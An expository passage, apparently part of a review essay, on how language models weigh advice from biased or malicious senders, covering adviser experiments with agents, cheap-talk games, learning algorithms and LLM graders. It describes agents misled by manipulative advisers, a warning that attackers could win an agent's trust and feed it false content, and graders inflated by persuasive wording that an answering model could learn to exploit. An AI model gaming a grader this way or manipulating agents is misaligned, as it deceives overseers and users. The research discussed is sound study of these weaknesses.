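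The high correlations, like those for Oktar and colleagues' human participants, don't show whether the models discounted the messages enough. A model could also achieve a high correlation by repeating the familiar advice to distrust anyone on commission. Oktar and colleagues' second experiment would be a harder test, because the adviser shared his bonus with the listener, so a larger bonus was a reason to rate the card more highly.

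### Agents that follow bad advice

Robinson and colleagues tested newer models (Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8) on tasks where bad advice had consequences. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, was given the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. The models were told only that an external adviser was offering a suggestion.

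The reported averages imply the following success rates.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Average if half of advisers are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Advice | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Advice, with a warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Advice, with a Bayesian procedure | 67% | 74% | 70% |

By these figures, the models gained from having an adviser only if more than about two-thirds of advisers were helpful. Nobody told them the share, so being willing to listen wasn't unreasonable in itself. But they could have judged the advice on its content. When asked to rate the recommended action on a scale from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious recommendations −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser instead. They suggest that RLHF may be responsible, because it rewards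 models for going along with users.

Robinson and colleagues warned models that the advice might be helpful or manipulative, and told them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. The warning made the models do better with malicious advisers and worse with helpful ones, by similar amounts. *Correction or Manipulation?*, a 2026 paper on how AI agents respond to pressure from users, offers a way to interpret this result. It uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well an agent can tell right claims from wrong ones and how readily it gives way. Suppose an agent accepts 80 percent of correct claims and 60 percent of wrong ones, and after a warning accepts 40 and 20 percent. In the standard version of the theory, the agent has become harder to persuade, but its ability to tell the claims apart hasn't changed. Robinson and colleagues' warning seems to have worked in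 much the same way.

The Bayesian procedure did better by keeping the adviser's words out of the decision. One query extracts the recommended action, a second values that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The procedure starts with a trust score of 0.5 and raises it if the recommended action looks good. By the paper's formulas, a positive value *v* for that action raises the score to 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after one piece of advice. It follows the adviser only if the score exceeds the model's own success rate. For a model that succeeds 71 percent of the time, *v* would have to be above 0.92, but the average value for helpful advice was 0.54.

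The procedure therefore mostly ignores the adviser in tasks with a single decision, which is why it protected the models so well and why they lost most of the benefit of good advice. If half of advisers are malicious, models using the procedure succeed no more often on average than a model with no adviser. All of these figures come from only 24 tasks.

Robinson and colleagues hid the adviser's aim, so their experiment tests whether models notice bad advice, not whether they adjust to a known incentive. Models may also be less careful with speakers they already trust. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) found this in Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify enemies hidden among them. The paper warns that an attacker could win an agent's trust and then feed it misleading content.

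### Language models in sender-receiver games

In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the models were told the sender's incentives. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained, and the second player had the harder images. After guessing, the second player saw either deliberate advice from the first player or the first player's real answer, secretly observed, and could then revise the guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses less towards advice than towards observed answers. They also moved them less when the players were competing than when they shared the reward, and this difference was larger than for people.

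Trust therefore fell as interests diverged, though the experiment doesn't show whether it fell by the right amount. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60 percent of the way towards the first player's number in three of four cases. People moved 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent towards observed answers. Wu and colleagues worry that reasoning makes models too trusting. But the first player had the easier images, so it may have been sensible to move far towards an observed answer, and people may have moved too little.

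Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, with biases of up to 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. Informativeness fell as the bias rose, but the models still revealed far more than equilibrium allows. On a measure where 1 means that messages reveal the state fully, they scored 0.82 at the largest bias, when the most informative equilibrium would score 0.18. (The average leaves out Llama, which often broke the required format.)

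The models usually added the bias to the state, as a level-1 sender does, so a receiver who knew the bias could recover the true state. Telling them to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

People overcommunicate as well, and at biases this small the models may not be much more forthcoming than Cai and Wang's senders were.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could calculate the equilibrium. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The researchers then gave the models a number of intervals too large for any equilibrium, which a model that was calculating could notice. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an interval from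 the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of these messages, and no other model did so in more than 2 percent.

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore gave some sign of checking the answer instead of filling in a pattern. Even that model may have recalled the formula, which is standard and very likely appears in its training text. The models also had no reason to use the equilibrium unprompted, because the receiver in this study was a statistical rule fitted to the senders' messages. The rule corrected for exaggeration automatically, and vagueness only added to the sender's losses. The results don't show whether a language model acting as the receiver would make the same correction.

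### Learning a discount from payoffs alone

A receiver can learn to discount messages correctly without knowing that senders have motives. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning algorithms play Crawford and Sobel's game, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. For each message, the receiving algorithm keeps an estimate of each possible action's payoff. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it chose, moving it a tenth of the way towards the payoff it got. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

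Suppose the sender adds 0.2 to the state, so that the message "0.6" means 0.4. The receiver's payoff is minus the squared error.

| Receiver's action after "0.6" | Payoff if the sender adds 0.2 | Payoff if the sender adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

After enough rounds, the algorithm will choose 0.4 when it receives the message "0.6". It has learned to subtract 0.2, although it has no information about what the sender wants and does not process the literal meaning of the message.

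But this receiver can't anticipate how a new incentive will change the sender's messages. If the incentive leads the sender to add 0.4, a Bayesian who knows about the change adjusts at once, while the algorithm keeps choosing the action 0.4 and losing. Its payoff estimate for that action falls towards −0.04 but never below it, and its old estimate for 0.2 is also −0.04, so it will discover that 0.2 is now better only by trying it. Condorelli and Furlan's algorithms experiment less as they learn, so they could miss a change that came late enough.

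In Condorelli and Furlan's main simulations, the two algorithms nearly always settled close to an equilibrium. Messages became less informative as the bias grew, and at intermediate biases play matched the most or second most informative equilibrium. In one exception, when low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation for this.

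In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), algorithms overcommunicate even though they have no dislike of lying and no honest starting point. The sender learns from payoffs, while the receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it perfectly. When the sender is biased, its strategy never settles. In most low states, it keeps switching to the message it had been using for a slightly higher state, and the receiver keeps decoding the new meaning. In simulations, both earned more than in any equilibrium of the ordinary game.

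A language model that summarizes an advertisement rarely receives information about the product's actual quality, so it lacks the feedback these receivers learn from. Developers could provide that feedback in training by rewarding models for accurately judging products of known quality. But a model might then learn how much to discount claims from the sellers in its training data and wrongly apply the same discount to sellers with different incentives.

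### Language models as graders

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Mathematics is a good test of these graders because persuasive wording doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as graders on six sets of mathematical problems. All of them were susceptible to persuasive language, and they often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that used it. The bias persisted when the graders compared two solutions instead of scoring one.

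False precision can mislead models in a similar way. A survey of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a claimed margin of 1 point for such a survey is either mistaken or invented. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) put fabricated statistics with impossibly narrow margins into discussions where several sources disagreed. In more than a million trials, six models reliably detected the fabrications in isolation but treated them as valid when combining sources. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues' agents could judge a recommendation's value when asked but didn't act on that judgement.

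*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge hard legal cases and found that some were much easier to persuade than others. A grader needs to be somewhat persuadable to be useful for questions that depend on argument. The paper doesn't set a correct level of persuadability or assess whether the decisions were good, so its results can't show which models were too easily persuaded.

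The mathematical results matter more for training. If a developer uses a grader's scores as the reward, the answering model can learn which phrases raise its score, which could lead to the over-optimization that researchers have measured with reward models. The developer could test for this by rewriting a sample of wrong answers in plainer language and checking whether their scores fall.
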